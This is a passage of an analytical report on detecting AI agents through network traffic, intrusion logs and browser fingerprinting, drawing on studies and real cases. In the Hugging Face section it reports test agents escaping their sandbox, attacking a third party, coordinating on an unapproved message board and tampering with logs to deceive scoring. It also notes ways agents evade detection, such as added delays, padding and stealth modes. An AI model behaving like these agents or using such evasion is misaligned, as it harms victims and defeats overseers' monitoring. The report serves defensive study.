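Analysing more of an episode at once may improve detection. All five methods that classify connections one by one and then combine the results detected at most 30% of malicious episodes. Deep Fingerprinting, which analyses the traffic of the whole episode, detected 85% with two false alarms, but AWF also analyses whole episodes and did worst of all. Even Deep Fingerprinting would be hard to use where misuse is rare. If one episode in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would produce about 12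 false alarms for each malicious episode detected.

Li and colleagues also tried to classify each episode into one of five broad kinds of activity. The best method was right 72.7% of the time. Methods often failed to distinguish assessing scientific evidence from general question answering, since both consist mostly of searching, reading and writing an answer.

All the traffic in ANT came from agents, so a method could score perfectly on it and still be unable to tell an agent from a person or a script. On the agent's own network, the most direct evidence that a model is involved remains a connection to a known model service. Traffic to other sites between bursts to that service would strengthen the case for an agent. But a person who reads web pages while chatting with a model might produce a similar pattern, as might a script that sends each page it downloads to a model for a summary. None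 of these studies measured how often a rule based on this pattern would be wrong.

### What the target's network can see

The standard tools on the target's side are rule-based systems such as Snort and Suricata. These open-source programs search traffic for signatures, such as a fragment of database code in a web request. Rules about content work only on readable traffic, so the defender must either decrypt the traffic or place the sensor behind the machine that decrypts it.

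If an agent attacks a website with sqlmap, a common tool that searches for flaws in how a site queries its database, a simple rule can detect the attack because sqlmap puts its own name in the user-agent string by default. The rule would raise the same alert if a person or a script had started sqlmap, so the alert is good evidence of an attack but doesn't indicate who or what chose the tool.

An agent can also write its own requests. A rule that looks for sqlmap's name will not match them, but a rule that looks for a general technique may. If the agent logs in with a stolen password, a content rule may have nothing to match, because the request has the same form as the real user's.

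An anomaly detector could flag an agent that contacts hundreds of machines or downloads far more data than usual, but it would flag a script for the same reason. An agent that made ten well-chosen requests might stay within the normal range. The order and timing of those requests may be better evidence of whether a model chose them, and investigators have used both to try to recognise agents in real intrusions.

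Measurements of how often these systems raise alerts on agents are hard to find. None of the traffic studies described here ran Snort or Suricata against a penetration test carried out by an agent. The nearest evidence comes from ANT's web shop, where in one episode the agent explored the shop, listed the addresses through which programs can query it, and then tried to insert database commands. Existing rules cover steps like these, and the high detection rates on this task suggest that such attacks are conspicuous. But those rates came from classifiers trained on labelled traffic from the agents' own machines, including the calls to the model, so they don't show how often alerts would be raised at a target, which receives only the attack traffic.

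A more useful experiment would give people, scripts and agents the same target and goals, and run a standard set of detection rules over all the traffic. Counting the alerts per attack would show whether agents trigger fewer than other attackers do. Differences in the alerts between the three groups would show whether alerts help to identify an agent. The test would also need traffic from ordinary visitors to measure false alarms.

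### New harnesses, hidden models and padding

Traffic classifiers learn from examples, so their results may not hold for an agent that works differently from those examples. Li and colleagues randomly split each task's episodes between training and testing, so the same harnesses and models probably appeared in both. ANT's results don't show how well a method would recognise misuse through a harness absent from its training data.

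Pouryousef and colleagues tested one such change, in how teams of agents communicate. They recorded teams working on ten kinds of task. In some teams a central planner coordinated all communication, while in others the agents exchanged messages directly. A classifier trained and tested on the same type of team identified the task with 83% accuracy. When it was tested on the other type, accuracy fell to 52%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

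Even adding instructions before and after a user's prompt reduced the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Two models with the same base but different later training were still easy to tell apart. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that a fingerprint reflects the whole deployed system, not just the model's design. A provider's routine update could therefore make an old fingerprint unreliable, even if the agent's owner changed nothing.

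Finding the model service can also be difficult. A network sensor can log DNS lookups as they happen, so it avoids the expiring cache that limited Agent Detector. But Canale and Soulis point out that an agent can reach a model in many ways, such as through an aggregator, which offers many companies' models through one service, or a cloud platform that gives each customer its own subdomain. Users can switch many agents between these routes by changing one setting. Network traffic also doesn't show which program opened a connection, and a company's sensor misses traffic from a laptop connected to another network.

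If an agent's model runs locally, a network observer sees only the traffic from the agent's tools. Li and colleagues retrained eight methods without the model calls, and the methods still identified the kind of activity with 39–63% accuracy. Such classification might help an administrator work out what a known agent is doing. It is much weaker evidence that an agent is present, because a person or a script can search, download from and query the same sites.

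Padding and batching hide some of the remaining information. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding, sending tokens in groups and inserting extra packets. Each made their attack less effective, but none stopped it. Hiding sizes alone would leave the timing of the work visible. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every feature based on packet size or data volume from their classifier, it still identified the teams' tasks with 54–59% accuracy, compared with about 85% with all the features.

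Hiding the timing of the traffic as well would require delays or constant dummy traffic, which makes a service slower or more expensive. Commercial providers may be unwilling to accept this for every user. Someone who wants to hide a single agent has easier options, such as routing the traffic through a private relay that adds padding, or asking the provider to send each response in one piece. The second option hides the timing of individual tokens but still reveals the response's approximate length and how long the model took to produce it.

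### The privacy cost

Records that help a defender find agents can also expose people who use agents lawfully. McDonald and Bar Or present *Whisper Leak* as a warning about surveillance. An internet provider or government could use the method to look for people who discuss political dissent or a health condition with a model. An employer that recorded packet sizes and timing to find unapproved agents would hold the same kind of data.

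Zhang and colleagues tested whether an observer could infer someone's occupation from the agents they use. The method's top three guesses included the right category of occupation 73.9% of the time for 3,306 simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real people in a survey.

The survey result is weaker than it looks. Managers, technologists and clerical or service workers made up 33 of the 49 participants, so guessing those three categories for everyone would have been right 67% of the time. The participants also only reported which agents they would use, and the researchers simulated the errors that traffic analysis would introduce, so the survey didn't test whether occupations could be inferred from participants' actual traffic. For the simulated users, guessing the three largest categories would have been right only about 52% of the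 time, so their choice of agents did reveal something about their occupations. But language models generated those users' working days and chose their agents, and real people's habits may be less regular.

Some agents have a purpose that is revealing in itself, such as advice on one disease or religion, so recognising a single visit may be enough to expose a user, even if their occupation can't be guessed accurately. A company could reduce this risk by recording only which model services its machines contact and deleting packet sizes and timing. It could still find many unapproved tools, but it would lose the burst patterns that all of the traffic classifiers above rely on.

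## Inferring an agent from speed and adaptation: the evidence of real intrusions

The victim of an intrusion rarely has access to the attacker's computer or to the attacker's traffic with a model provider. It has its own logs, which list actions and their times. Investigators who infer from such a list that an AI agent was at work usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. The intruder acted faster than a person could, or for longer.
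2. The intruder adapted to what it found in ways that a script could not.
3. Therefore a model was choosing the actions.

The argument uses speed to rule out people and adaptation to rule out scripts, but a person using scripts can produce both without a model. For example, someone who runs a scan, studies the results and then runs a different scan will leave a log with thousands of rapid requests and a sensible change of plan. The argument works only if the intruder responded to something unforeseen faster than a person could have read it and typed a reply.

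### What speed and stamina rule out

High speed rules out one person typing every command, but not a script, since even a simple scanning program can send hundreds of requests a second. Comparisons with manual work can obscure this. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a case in which Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, watched an agent do "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". A script that sorted the same targets by a fixed rule would also have saved most of those hours.

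Long hours of activity are even weaker evidence of an agent, because people can work in shifts and a script runs until someone stops it. Parallel activity doesn't require an agent either, since a team of ten people can attack ten machines at once.

Mixed operation, in which a person works with AI, is harder to rule out. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes an unsophisticated, Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services and compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in under six weeks. The attacker got in through exposed management ports and weak passwords, though the scale alone might suggest an agent or a large team. In another case, which OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* reports, one person used agents for reconnaissance and tool-building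 and then extorted the victim. We can't tell from the 72-hour total which decisions were the attacker's and which were the model's.

A slow intruder may still be an agent. An operator can add a delay to the harness with one line of code, and an agent may also be slow because its tools are slow. Attackers can therefore evade a detector that requires high speed by slowing their agents down.

### What adaptation rules out

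Scripts can respond to what they find, within limits. Attack tools often try a second method when the first fails, and an attacker can have a model write a script with hundreds of such fallbacks before the attack begins. On an ordinary server, that script may look as flexible as an agent. A response helps distinguish an agent from a script only if it deals with something that no script author could have anticipated.

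Suppose an intruder opens a file of staff notes saying that the backups have moved to a machine named after the founder's dog, then searches old newsletters to find the dog's name. The intruder is very unlikely to be a fixed script but could be a person, so the timing matters too. If the search begins four seconds after the server sent the file, a person would have had to read the notes, think of the newsletters and type the query in that time.

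One quick response could be a coincidence, because the intruder may already have planned the search. Dozens of quick responses, in several sessions at once, would be hard to explain without a model. To find them, a defender needs the content of each response and the exact time of each action, not just a count of actions per hour. Even with that data, an agent that waits for a person to approve every step would look much like a person.

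### GTG-1002: a provider reads its own logs

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the group's activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. The group had built a framework around Claude Code and used it to target roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

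People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person then reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that people made four to six such decisions per campaign and that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

According to the report, the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The evidence cited is thousands of requests at peak and sustained rates of several a second. Anthropic first published a figure of thousands of requests per second and corrected it the next day. Several requests a second is too fast for a person but easy for a script, so the rate alone can't prove that a model was choosing the actions.

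Anthropic already knew from its records of Claude's use that a model was involved, and instead used the request rate to work out how closely people were supervising it. Speed is good evidence for this narrower question, since nobody can approve several requests a second one by one. Anthropic also noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

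The figure of 80–90% is less certain. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured effort, and acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude. Any work the group did by hand or with another company's model would be missing from its records.

The targets had much less evidence to work from. The group relied mainly on standard open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which people and scripts also use. Anthropic's report includes no logs from the targets, so it doesn't establish whether any of them could have recognised an agent.

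### Sysdig's case: administrator rights in eight minutes

An intrusion on November 28, 2025 gives a better test of what a target can infer. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed it for the security company Sysdig from CloudTrail, the log that AWS keeps of actions in a customer's account, and from files that the intruder left in the customer's storage. These were the main events:

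| Time from start (h:min) | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Took a user's credentials from publicly readable storage |
| 0:06 | Failed to take on two administrator roles, but succeeded with three others |
| 0:08 | Replaced the code of a small program that ran with administrator rights |
| 0:11 | Created a new administrator account |
| 0:58–1:51 | Called AI models hosted in the victim's account 13 times |
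| 1:42 | Started an expensive machine for AI training, after failing to start a larger one |
| 1:51 | Lost access |

Eight minutes is fast, but a practised person or a prepared tool could have followed the route to administrator rights, which was already known and documented. The intruder also showed some adaptation, replacing the program's code three times to target first a user called "adminGH", who was not an administrator, and eventually one called "frick", who was. No list of common names would include "frick", but a script could look up which users have administrator rights, and a person could change one name in a prepared program. The published timeline places all three versions at minute eight, which is too coarse to separate these possibilities.

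Brucato and Clark also argue that a model wrote the code, citing its comments, its thorough error handling and how quickly it appeared. The speed is weak evidence, because CloudTrail can record when the intruder uploaded the code but not when anyone wrote it, and much of it could have been written beforehand.

Brucato and Clark's most distinctive evidence is a set of invented details. The intruder tried to enter accounts that didn't belong to the victim's organisation, including 123456789012 and 210987654321. A setup script tried to download training code from a nonexistent repository under Anthropic's name. Language models sometimes produce plausible names or numbers that refer to nothing, and Brucato and Clark treat these details as signs that a model produced them.

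The repository is stronger evidence than the account numbers. People use digits in sequence as placeholders, so someone who forgot to edit an example would have tried the same accounts. A person is less likely to invent a plausible repository and write an instruction to download it. But the script's author included the comment "if exists" and wrote the script to continue if the download failed, so the guess may have been deliberate.

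An invented detail is also evidence about who wrote the text rather than who ran the attack, since a model may have written the setup script a week earlier. The detail would show that a model was choosing actions during the intrusion only if it depended on something the intruder had just found. An example would be a false account number based on the victim's own naming scheme.

An AI agent's fabrications can also be hard to recognise from the target's side. Claude told GTG-1002's operators that it had obtained credentials, but they didn't work. If anyone tried them, the target would have recorded only failed logins, which are common in any password-guessing attack. Brucato and Clark expect such mistakes to become rarer as models improve, so their absence will become weaker evidence against an AI agent.

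The intruder also named one session "claude-session". The name might come from an agent's harness, but the intruder was trying to access Claude models through the victim's account and may have named the session after that goal.

The intruder's speed was hard to measure because the intruder changed network address for each request and used 19 identities. Counting requests per address would have detected little. An investigator has to link the activity through the credentials, tracing which identity created or took over the next. The resulting timeline lists nothing between minutes 11 and 58, which could mean that a person was deciding what to do or that an agent was waiting for instructions.

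The combined evidence makes it likely that a model wrote some of the intruder's code, but it fits mixed operation at least as well as it fits an agent. It supports Brucato and Clark's description of the intrusion as "AI-assisted" better than their suggestion that a model made decisions in real time.

### Cairn: one operation at very different speeds

IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that in September 2026, Amazon found a Cairn server that its operator had left open to the internet without a password. Cairn is an open-source framework that runs AI agents for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The server held the operator's prompts and settings and the agents' activity, so Amazon could examine the operation from the attacker's side.

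The operation began on September 8, lasted about 48 hours and targeted universities in East Asia outside mainland China. The operator gave the agents lists of addresses and the goal of gaining control of the machines. Mynavi News reports that the agents chose the individual steps themselves.

On one server the agents found MONAI Label, an application used in medical imaging research. About 11 minutes after they began mapping its interface, they were using a flaw to write files to parts of the server that should have been closed to them. In a later session they used the same flaw to take full control. Amazon found no earlier advisory, fix or mention of the flaw, so the agents probably discovered it during the attack.

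The university's own logs would have been harder to interpret. An attacker who already knew the flaw could have used it within seconds, so a faster attack would have been weaker evidence that the attacker had found it during the attack. A series of failed attempts, each based on the server's last response, would be better evidence. Even that might not rule out a skilled person, who could perhaps find a simple flaw in 11 minutes.

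Two failed attacks show that a single speed threshold would achieve little. The agents took 148 actions against a database at one university in about 16 hours, or one every six and a half minutes. They tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords against a server at another university in a little over six hours, which is more than one a second and over 500 times the first rate. A threshold that caught the password guessing would miss the database attack, and it would also catch ordinary scripts that guess passwords.

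The agents chose their own methods, but the exposed server also showed that a human operator chose some of the targets. After the agents had broken into one university's network, the operator supplied a connection to it and directed them to more machines.

The server was excellent evidence that agents were involved, but Amazon was less certain who the operator was. It linked the operation to China with only moderate confidence, based on prompts in simplified Chinese, timestamps in China's time zone and the choice of universities.

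### Hugging Face: what the victim knew before OpenAI came forward

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They were apparently looking for solutions to the test, ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. The case is unusually valuable because Hugging Face committed itself to an explanation before OpenAI confirmed it.

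In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish. It described many thousands of actions spread across short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). The software appeared to be built on a harness for security research. Hugging Face named no operator and didn't know which model was involved, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any.

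Hugging Face was right that agents were involved, but it may not have been able to establish this from its own logs alone. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a timeline that the company published on July 27. The agents had taken over an outside sandbox and launched the attack from it. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, and matched these to its own platform logs.

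The July 16 disclosure already mentions an "attacker action log" with more than 17,000 events. The similar number suggests that Hugging Face had the sandbox logs by then, and that the logs contributed to its conclusion. If so, the conclusion doesn't show what a victim can infer from its own records.

Hugging Face detected an intrusion through a combination of alerts from its own security systems, and language models helped to sort those alerts. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that several systems had raised alerts that nobody connected at the time, because the alerts' priority was too low. The agents also compressed and encoded much of their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the encoding key.

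Defenders could recognise the attack without knowing that an agent was carrying it out. The security company Elastic notes that its existing rules are designed to detect the kinds of behaviour involved, such as stealing credentials and moving between machines.

The speed was also less conclusive than the total suggests. Over four and a half days, 17,600 actions average one every 22 seconds. The busiest day had 7,677, or about one every 11 seconds. One person couldn't keep that up all day, but a small team might, and a script could go much faster. The total also includes the escape from OpenAI's test environment and other work outside Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face's logs would have covered only part of it.

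The pattern of failures is better evidence. Most of the actions led nowhere, according to Fortune (2026), and Hugging Face pointed out how quickly agents can replace a failed approach with another. A script can run through a list of alternatives, but it would struggle to keep devising new ones for an unfamiliar system. Others could check how strong this evidence is if the published figures included the delay between each failure and the next attempt.

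OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered OpenAI's involvement from traces that linked their investigations, not from the agents' behaviour. On July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an internal OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, remarks on how odd it was that OpenAI discovered its role while asking the victim for help.

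On July 21, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced safeguards for the test. Neither of Hugging Face's two suggestions was quite right. Hugging Face also couldn't tell from its logs that the attack was an unintended result of a test, with no human attacker directing it.

Later, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). With this access, they found that agents had coordinated through a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, all in separate sandboxes, but Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent". A victim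 may therefore see one persistent intruder when the operator's records show hundreds of agents.

However, having the records was not enough to detect the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym test and noticed agents exchanging messages through an internal server, but they decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. Agents can also interfere with the evidence. Greenblatt reports that some tried to tamper with logs to deceive the test's scoring system.

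### What a defender can conclude from the target's logs

The firmest attributions depended on evidence from outside the target. The table compares that evidence with what each target could probably have established on its own.

| Case | Evidence that identified a model | What the target's logs alone would probably support |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's records of Claude's use | An intrusion with common tools, much of it automated |
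| Sysdig's case | Invented details and coding style, all from the victim's account | An intrusion that used some model-written code |
| Cairn | Prompts and activity on the operator's exposed server | Password guessing at one university, and a new flaw exploited at another |
| Hugging Face | Agents' logs from the outside sandbox, later confirmed by OpenAI | A heavily automated intrusion, possibly by an agent, with an unknown operator |

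Of the four cases, only Sysdig's rests entirely on the target's evidence, and it is the least certain. Another case fits this pattern. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the research company OpenAnalysis linked Claude and OpenAI's Codex to intrusions at 14 or more companies, using logs it recovered from the agents themselves.

These cases may exaggerate the difference, because companies tend to publish what they can document well. Some victims may have recognised agents from their own logs without announcing it, and others may have blamed an agent for the work of a person with good scripts. None of the investigations measured how often inferring an agent from speed and adaptation gives the wrong answer.

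The reliability of this inference also depends on what share of intrusions involve an agent. Suppose, for illustration, that speed and adaptation together are 12 times as likely in intrusions that involve an agent as in those that don't. An intrusion showing both would have about a 20% chance of involving an agent if one intrusion in 50 does, but about an 86% chance if one in three does. Because this share can change, the same log could support different conclusions a few years apart.

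A defender with only the target's logs can still answer some questions with confidence. The rate of activity may establish that the client is automated, and the files an intruder leaves may show that a model helped to write them. But the defender can usually only estimate the probability that a model was choosing the actions. Keeping complete responses, exact times and failed attempts helps, and these records should be grouped by credential because network addresses may change with every request.

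A defender can also search public places for files the intruder left behind. OpenAI's agents left such files, and HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 of them. Stolen credentials, server names and storage accounts are worth sharing with model providers, who may be able to match them to their own records, though this won't work if the attacker runs a model privately. Hugging Face retrieved logs from an attacker's staging machine, but other victims may lack the means or legal authority to do so.

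Defenders can contain an intrusion before they know who or what is behind it. By July 16, Hugging Face had closed the route the agents used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, without knowing which model was involved or who was running it.

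## Recognising agents that visit websites

A website gets more information about a visitor's software than a server that receives only typed commands, because a browser sends details about itself with each request and runs the code on the page. That code can inspect the browser and record pointer movements, key presses and scrolling. The site's owner can't see the visitor's exchanges with a model, so they have to infer that a visitor is an agent from the software it uses and how it controls the browser.

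### What a website can observe

The evidence arrives in layers as a visit proceeds.

| Layer | When it arrives | What it contains | Example of a revealing trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | With the first packet | The IP address and the network it belongs to | A data centre's address |
| TLS | At the start of the encrypted connection | The encryption options the client offers | A list of options that no common browser sends |
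| HTTP headers | With each request | The declared name, preferred languages and purpose of the request | A browser name that contradicts another header |
| Browser properties | After the page's code runs | Screen size, processor cores, permissions | An unusual number of cores |
| Behaviour | Throughout the session | Pointer movement, clicks, typing, scrolling and their timing | Text that appears without key presses |

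Two studies tested how well these layers identify agents. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, recorded 1,383 visits to their own test websites by six web agents, older automation tools and people. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded 30 runs by each of six agents and three web crawlers (programs that follow links and download pages), along with visits by 30 people. Both studies tested Skyvern, Browser Use and an agent from ChatGPT.

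The declared name, or user-agent string, is the easiest trait to change because software can send any text. But a false name may contradict other information from the browser. Fayolle and colleagues could detect the change in an agent called Crawl4AI because its headers declared an older browser version than the browser reported to the page's code.

An agent's IP address depends on where the agent runs. ChatGPT Agent's visits always came from Cloudflare's infrastructure. Skyvern and the cloud version of Browser Use came through residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary home connections, and each used more than 30 networks. An agent running on the user's own computer has the same address as the user.

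A TLS fingerprint identifies the client's networking software. Before encryption begins, the client sends a list of the encryption methods and extensions it supports. A tool called JA4 condenses that list into a short code. ChatGPT Agent's code was unique in the study, but agents that controlled an ordinary Chrome browser often produced the same code as Chrome used by a person.

HTTP headers can reveal an agent through combinations that a real browser would never send. A browser labels each request with its purpose and where it came from. For example, a browser always requests an embedded image from within a page, so it would never label a request as being for an embedded image but coming from no page. Kang and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in 89% of Browser Use's requests.

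Browser properties often describe the machine an operator has rented. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a 1280 × 960 pixel screen, while Skyvern reported 32 cores. These values separated the agents well in the study, but an operator could change them by switching to a different type of machine.

An agent's behaviour on a page reflects how its harness reads and operates the page. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Skyvern inserted text directly into a field without pressing any keys. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents work from screenshots, so they moved the pointer to the field and typed each character. On another page, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it.

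Some agents have a stealth mode meant to hide such traits, but it can make them easier to detect, because hiding one trait helps only if the result is consistent with the others. Crawl4AI's stealth mode labelled its visits as coming from other websites and reported a permission state that doesn't exist in real browsers. Browser Use's stealth mode used data-centre addresses with a poor reputation, although its normal cloud mode used residential ones.

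### Why CAPTCHAs no longer settle the matter

A CAPTCHA is a task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Fayolle and colleagues protected their sites with a computational puzzle, two CAPTCHA systems, Cloudflare's free defences and simple blocking rules. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, passed every defence when they used the model Sonnet 4.5. Ordinary automation scripts also passed reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle.

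Passing a CAPTCHA doesn't show that the client is a person. Even if a person solved it, they may have been paid to do so for a bot. Failing one doesn't show what the client is either. ChatGPT Agent solved the visible puzzle that stopped most other agents, but it got stuck on Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs. Xu and Li propose the reverse, a reading task meant to admit models and stop scripts. It belongs with the traps discussed later.

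### Why a third class helps

Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors on recordings of people and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 agent sessions. The training data included no agents. One of the four, a two-class detector, classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human.

| Two-class detector | Agent sessions labelled human |
|---|---|
| MLP (a simple neural network) | 39.1% |
| SAINT (a transformer for tabular data) | 34.5% |
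| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 30.0% |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another) | 0% |

A two-class detector learns a boundary between the people and bots in its training data. An agent may differ greatly from both groups, but the detector must still label it as one or the other. That label depends partly on where the boundary lies in a region with no training examples. The MLP and SAINT gave agents an average bot probability of 0.633, not far above the 0.5 threshold.

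Adding agents to the training data as a third class solved the problem in this dataset. Across ten random splits of the data, all three types of detector found every agent and never labelled a person or bot as one.

However, the detectors received examples of agents and a new label for them at the same time. Detection depends on the examples, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a two-class detector would also have caught the agents if its training data had included them as bots. The third label lets a site treat agents differently from scripts. For example, a shop might want to admit an agent buying shoes but block a script copying its prices, which it couldn't do with a single "bot" label.

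XGBoost's perfect result also shows that two-class detectors can detect agents. Choudhary and colleagues consider this success fragile because XGBoost relied on coincidental traits, such as a lack of scroll events and clicks with no pointer movement before them. But the three-class detectors relied on much the same traits, so they may be equally fragile.

Those traits came from Playwright, the software Claude used to control the browser, not from Claude's reasoning. The researchers had designed four features to capture how an agent pauses for the model and then acts in a burst, but the detector still caught every agent without them. It also caught all 524 sessions in which the researchers replayed real people's pointer movements, partly because Playwright sent the final click separately from the movement. The researchers did not test agents that send input through the operating system, as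 a physical mouse does.

The study can't show how well the method separates agents from real scripts, because its bot data were drawn from statistical distributions rather than recorded from programs visiting a page. The simulated scripts made a sudden pointer jump before 55% of their clicks on average, while the recorded agents made none. A real script that used Playwright would probably leave the same traces as Claude did, so the detector might well label it an agent.

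### High accuracy on familiar agents

The two multi-layer studies used real automation tools and tried to identify each one by name. The table gives the share of visits that their classifiers labelled correctly. The columns aren't directly comparable because the studies used different sets of clients.

| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 59.6% | Not tested alone |
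| TLS | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| HTTP headers | Included in browser properties | 82.0% |
| Browser properties | 93.1% | Not tested |
| Request timing | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Behaviour on the page | Not tested | 100% |
| All of the study's layers | 99.3% | 100% |

In the tests by Kang and colleagues, network evidence alone was much weaker than evidence from inside the browser. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical TLS and HTTP fingerprints, and classifiers that used only one of those layers never identified Gemini correctly. The scores for the network layers were raised by crawlers, which were easy to recognise. Crawlers don't run a page's code, so the browser-based scores of 100% cover only agents and people.

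*FP-Agent* (2026) supports the finding about behaviour. Its classifier used typing, scrolling and mouse movement to tell seven browsing agents apart from people and from one another. Browser fingerprints helped little when several agents shared them. The classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. This comparison probably overstates the classifier's advantage, because it was trained to recognise agents of this kind.

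Behavioural evidence takes time to accumulate, so a site that wants to classify visitors before serving its content has little of it to use. In tests by Kang and colleagues, the combined classifier reached an F1 score of just over 60% after three requests, relying mostly on TLS and header data. They suggest placing a page with nothing sensitive on it in front of the protected content to gain time.

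Neither multi-layer study tested its classifiers on an agent that was missing from the training data. Fayolle and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the visits to training and 20% to testing, so visits by the same agent could fall in both groups. Kang and colleagues trained on 29 runs of each agent and tested on the remaining one.

The classifier would have to give a new agent one of its existing labels, which might be another agent or "human", just as the two-class detectors had to fit agents into one of their two classes. Researchers could test this by removing every visit by one agent, such as Skyvern, from the training data and checking whether the classifier still recognised it as some kind of agent. They could do the same with a new version of a familiar agent. Such tests are needed because several tools changed noticeably during the four months in which Fayolle and colleagues collected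 data.

Both tests also had limited human data. Fayolle and colleagues browsed by hand on the two Linux computers that also ran the local agents. This ensured that differences between a person and a local agent couldn't come from the computer, but two computers represent little of the variety of devices that visit a public website. Kang and colleagues recruited 30 people, but all of them used the researchers' laptop, so the network layers may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. When the researchers removed features that could reveal the source, the TLS classifier's F1 score for people fell from 0.966 to 0.836. The behavioural classifier still made no mistakes, but with only 30 people its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 10%.

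Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) report in *Known By Their Actions* that a script on a web page could use an agent's actions and their timing to identify which of 14 models was driving it. They regard this as a security risk, because an attacker could then choose an attack that works on that model. The result also suggests that a model leaves traces of its own, beyond those of the automation software, although telling 14 models apart is a different task from telling an agent from a script.

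### Scripts that use an agent's tools

Xu and Li tested that harder distinction with real scripts. Twelve people each did three shopping tasks twice on a test website. One task was to find a USB drive within a budget and put it in the cart. Six scripts and three agents did the same tasks repeatedly. There were 720 visits in total: 72 by people, 432 by scripts and 216 by agents.

Three of the scripts were disguised. One imitated a person by sending mouse and keyboard input through the operating system. The other two imitated agents by using Browser Use and Playwright MCP, tools normally operated by a model. Scripts and agents that used the same tools had identical TLS and HTTP fingerprints, and ordinary Chrome matched several of them too. Those fingerprints identify the tool, so they can't show whether a model is choosing the actions.

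The timing of requests differed more, with a typical gap of 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for scripts. But Xu and Li consider timing unreliable evidence because a script's author can easily add a delay.

The researchers therefore trained four classifiers on 40 features of the browser and the session, including counts of clicks and scrolls, the order of events and the gaps between them. They left out one script because it never opened a browser. They trained the classifiers on data from two tasks and eight people, tested them on the third task and the other four people, and repeated this with each task held out in turn.

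| Classifier | Correct, of 600 visits | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 600 | None |
| XGBoost | 593 | 7 agent visits labelled as scripts |
| RBF-SVM | 554 | 46 script visits labelled as agents |
| Logistic regression | 553 | 47 script visits labelled as agents |

The four classifiers had an average accuracy of 95.8%. The random forest's perfect score is encouraging, but nobody could have known before the test that it would do best. Logistic regression labelled 13% of the script visits as agents. On a site with 100 script visits for every agent visit, that rate would produce 13 false alarms per agent visit.

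All four classifiers recognised every human visit, but there were only 24, from four people. Each person's six visits probably resemble each other, so they aren't six independent tests. A classifier that failed on half of all people would still have a one in 16 chance of getting these four right. The study can't give a useful estimate of how often an ordinary visitor would be mistaken for an agent. Someone who uses a screen reader, for example, might produce a session unlike any in the study.

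Testing on new tasks and new people is stricter than testing on a random split of the data. But the same scripts and agents were used in training and testing, so the classifiers may have learned behaviour specific to those programs. Xu and Li recognise that a script might pass as an agent if it copied the click counts and pauses of a recorded agent session.

### Precursor: checking the whole session

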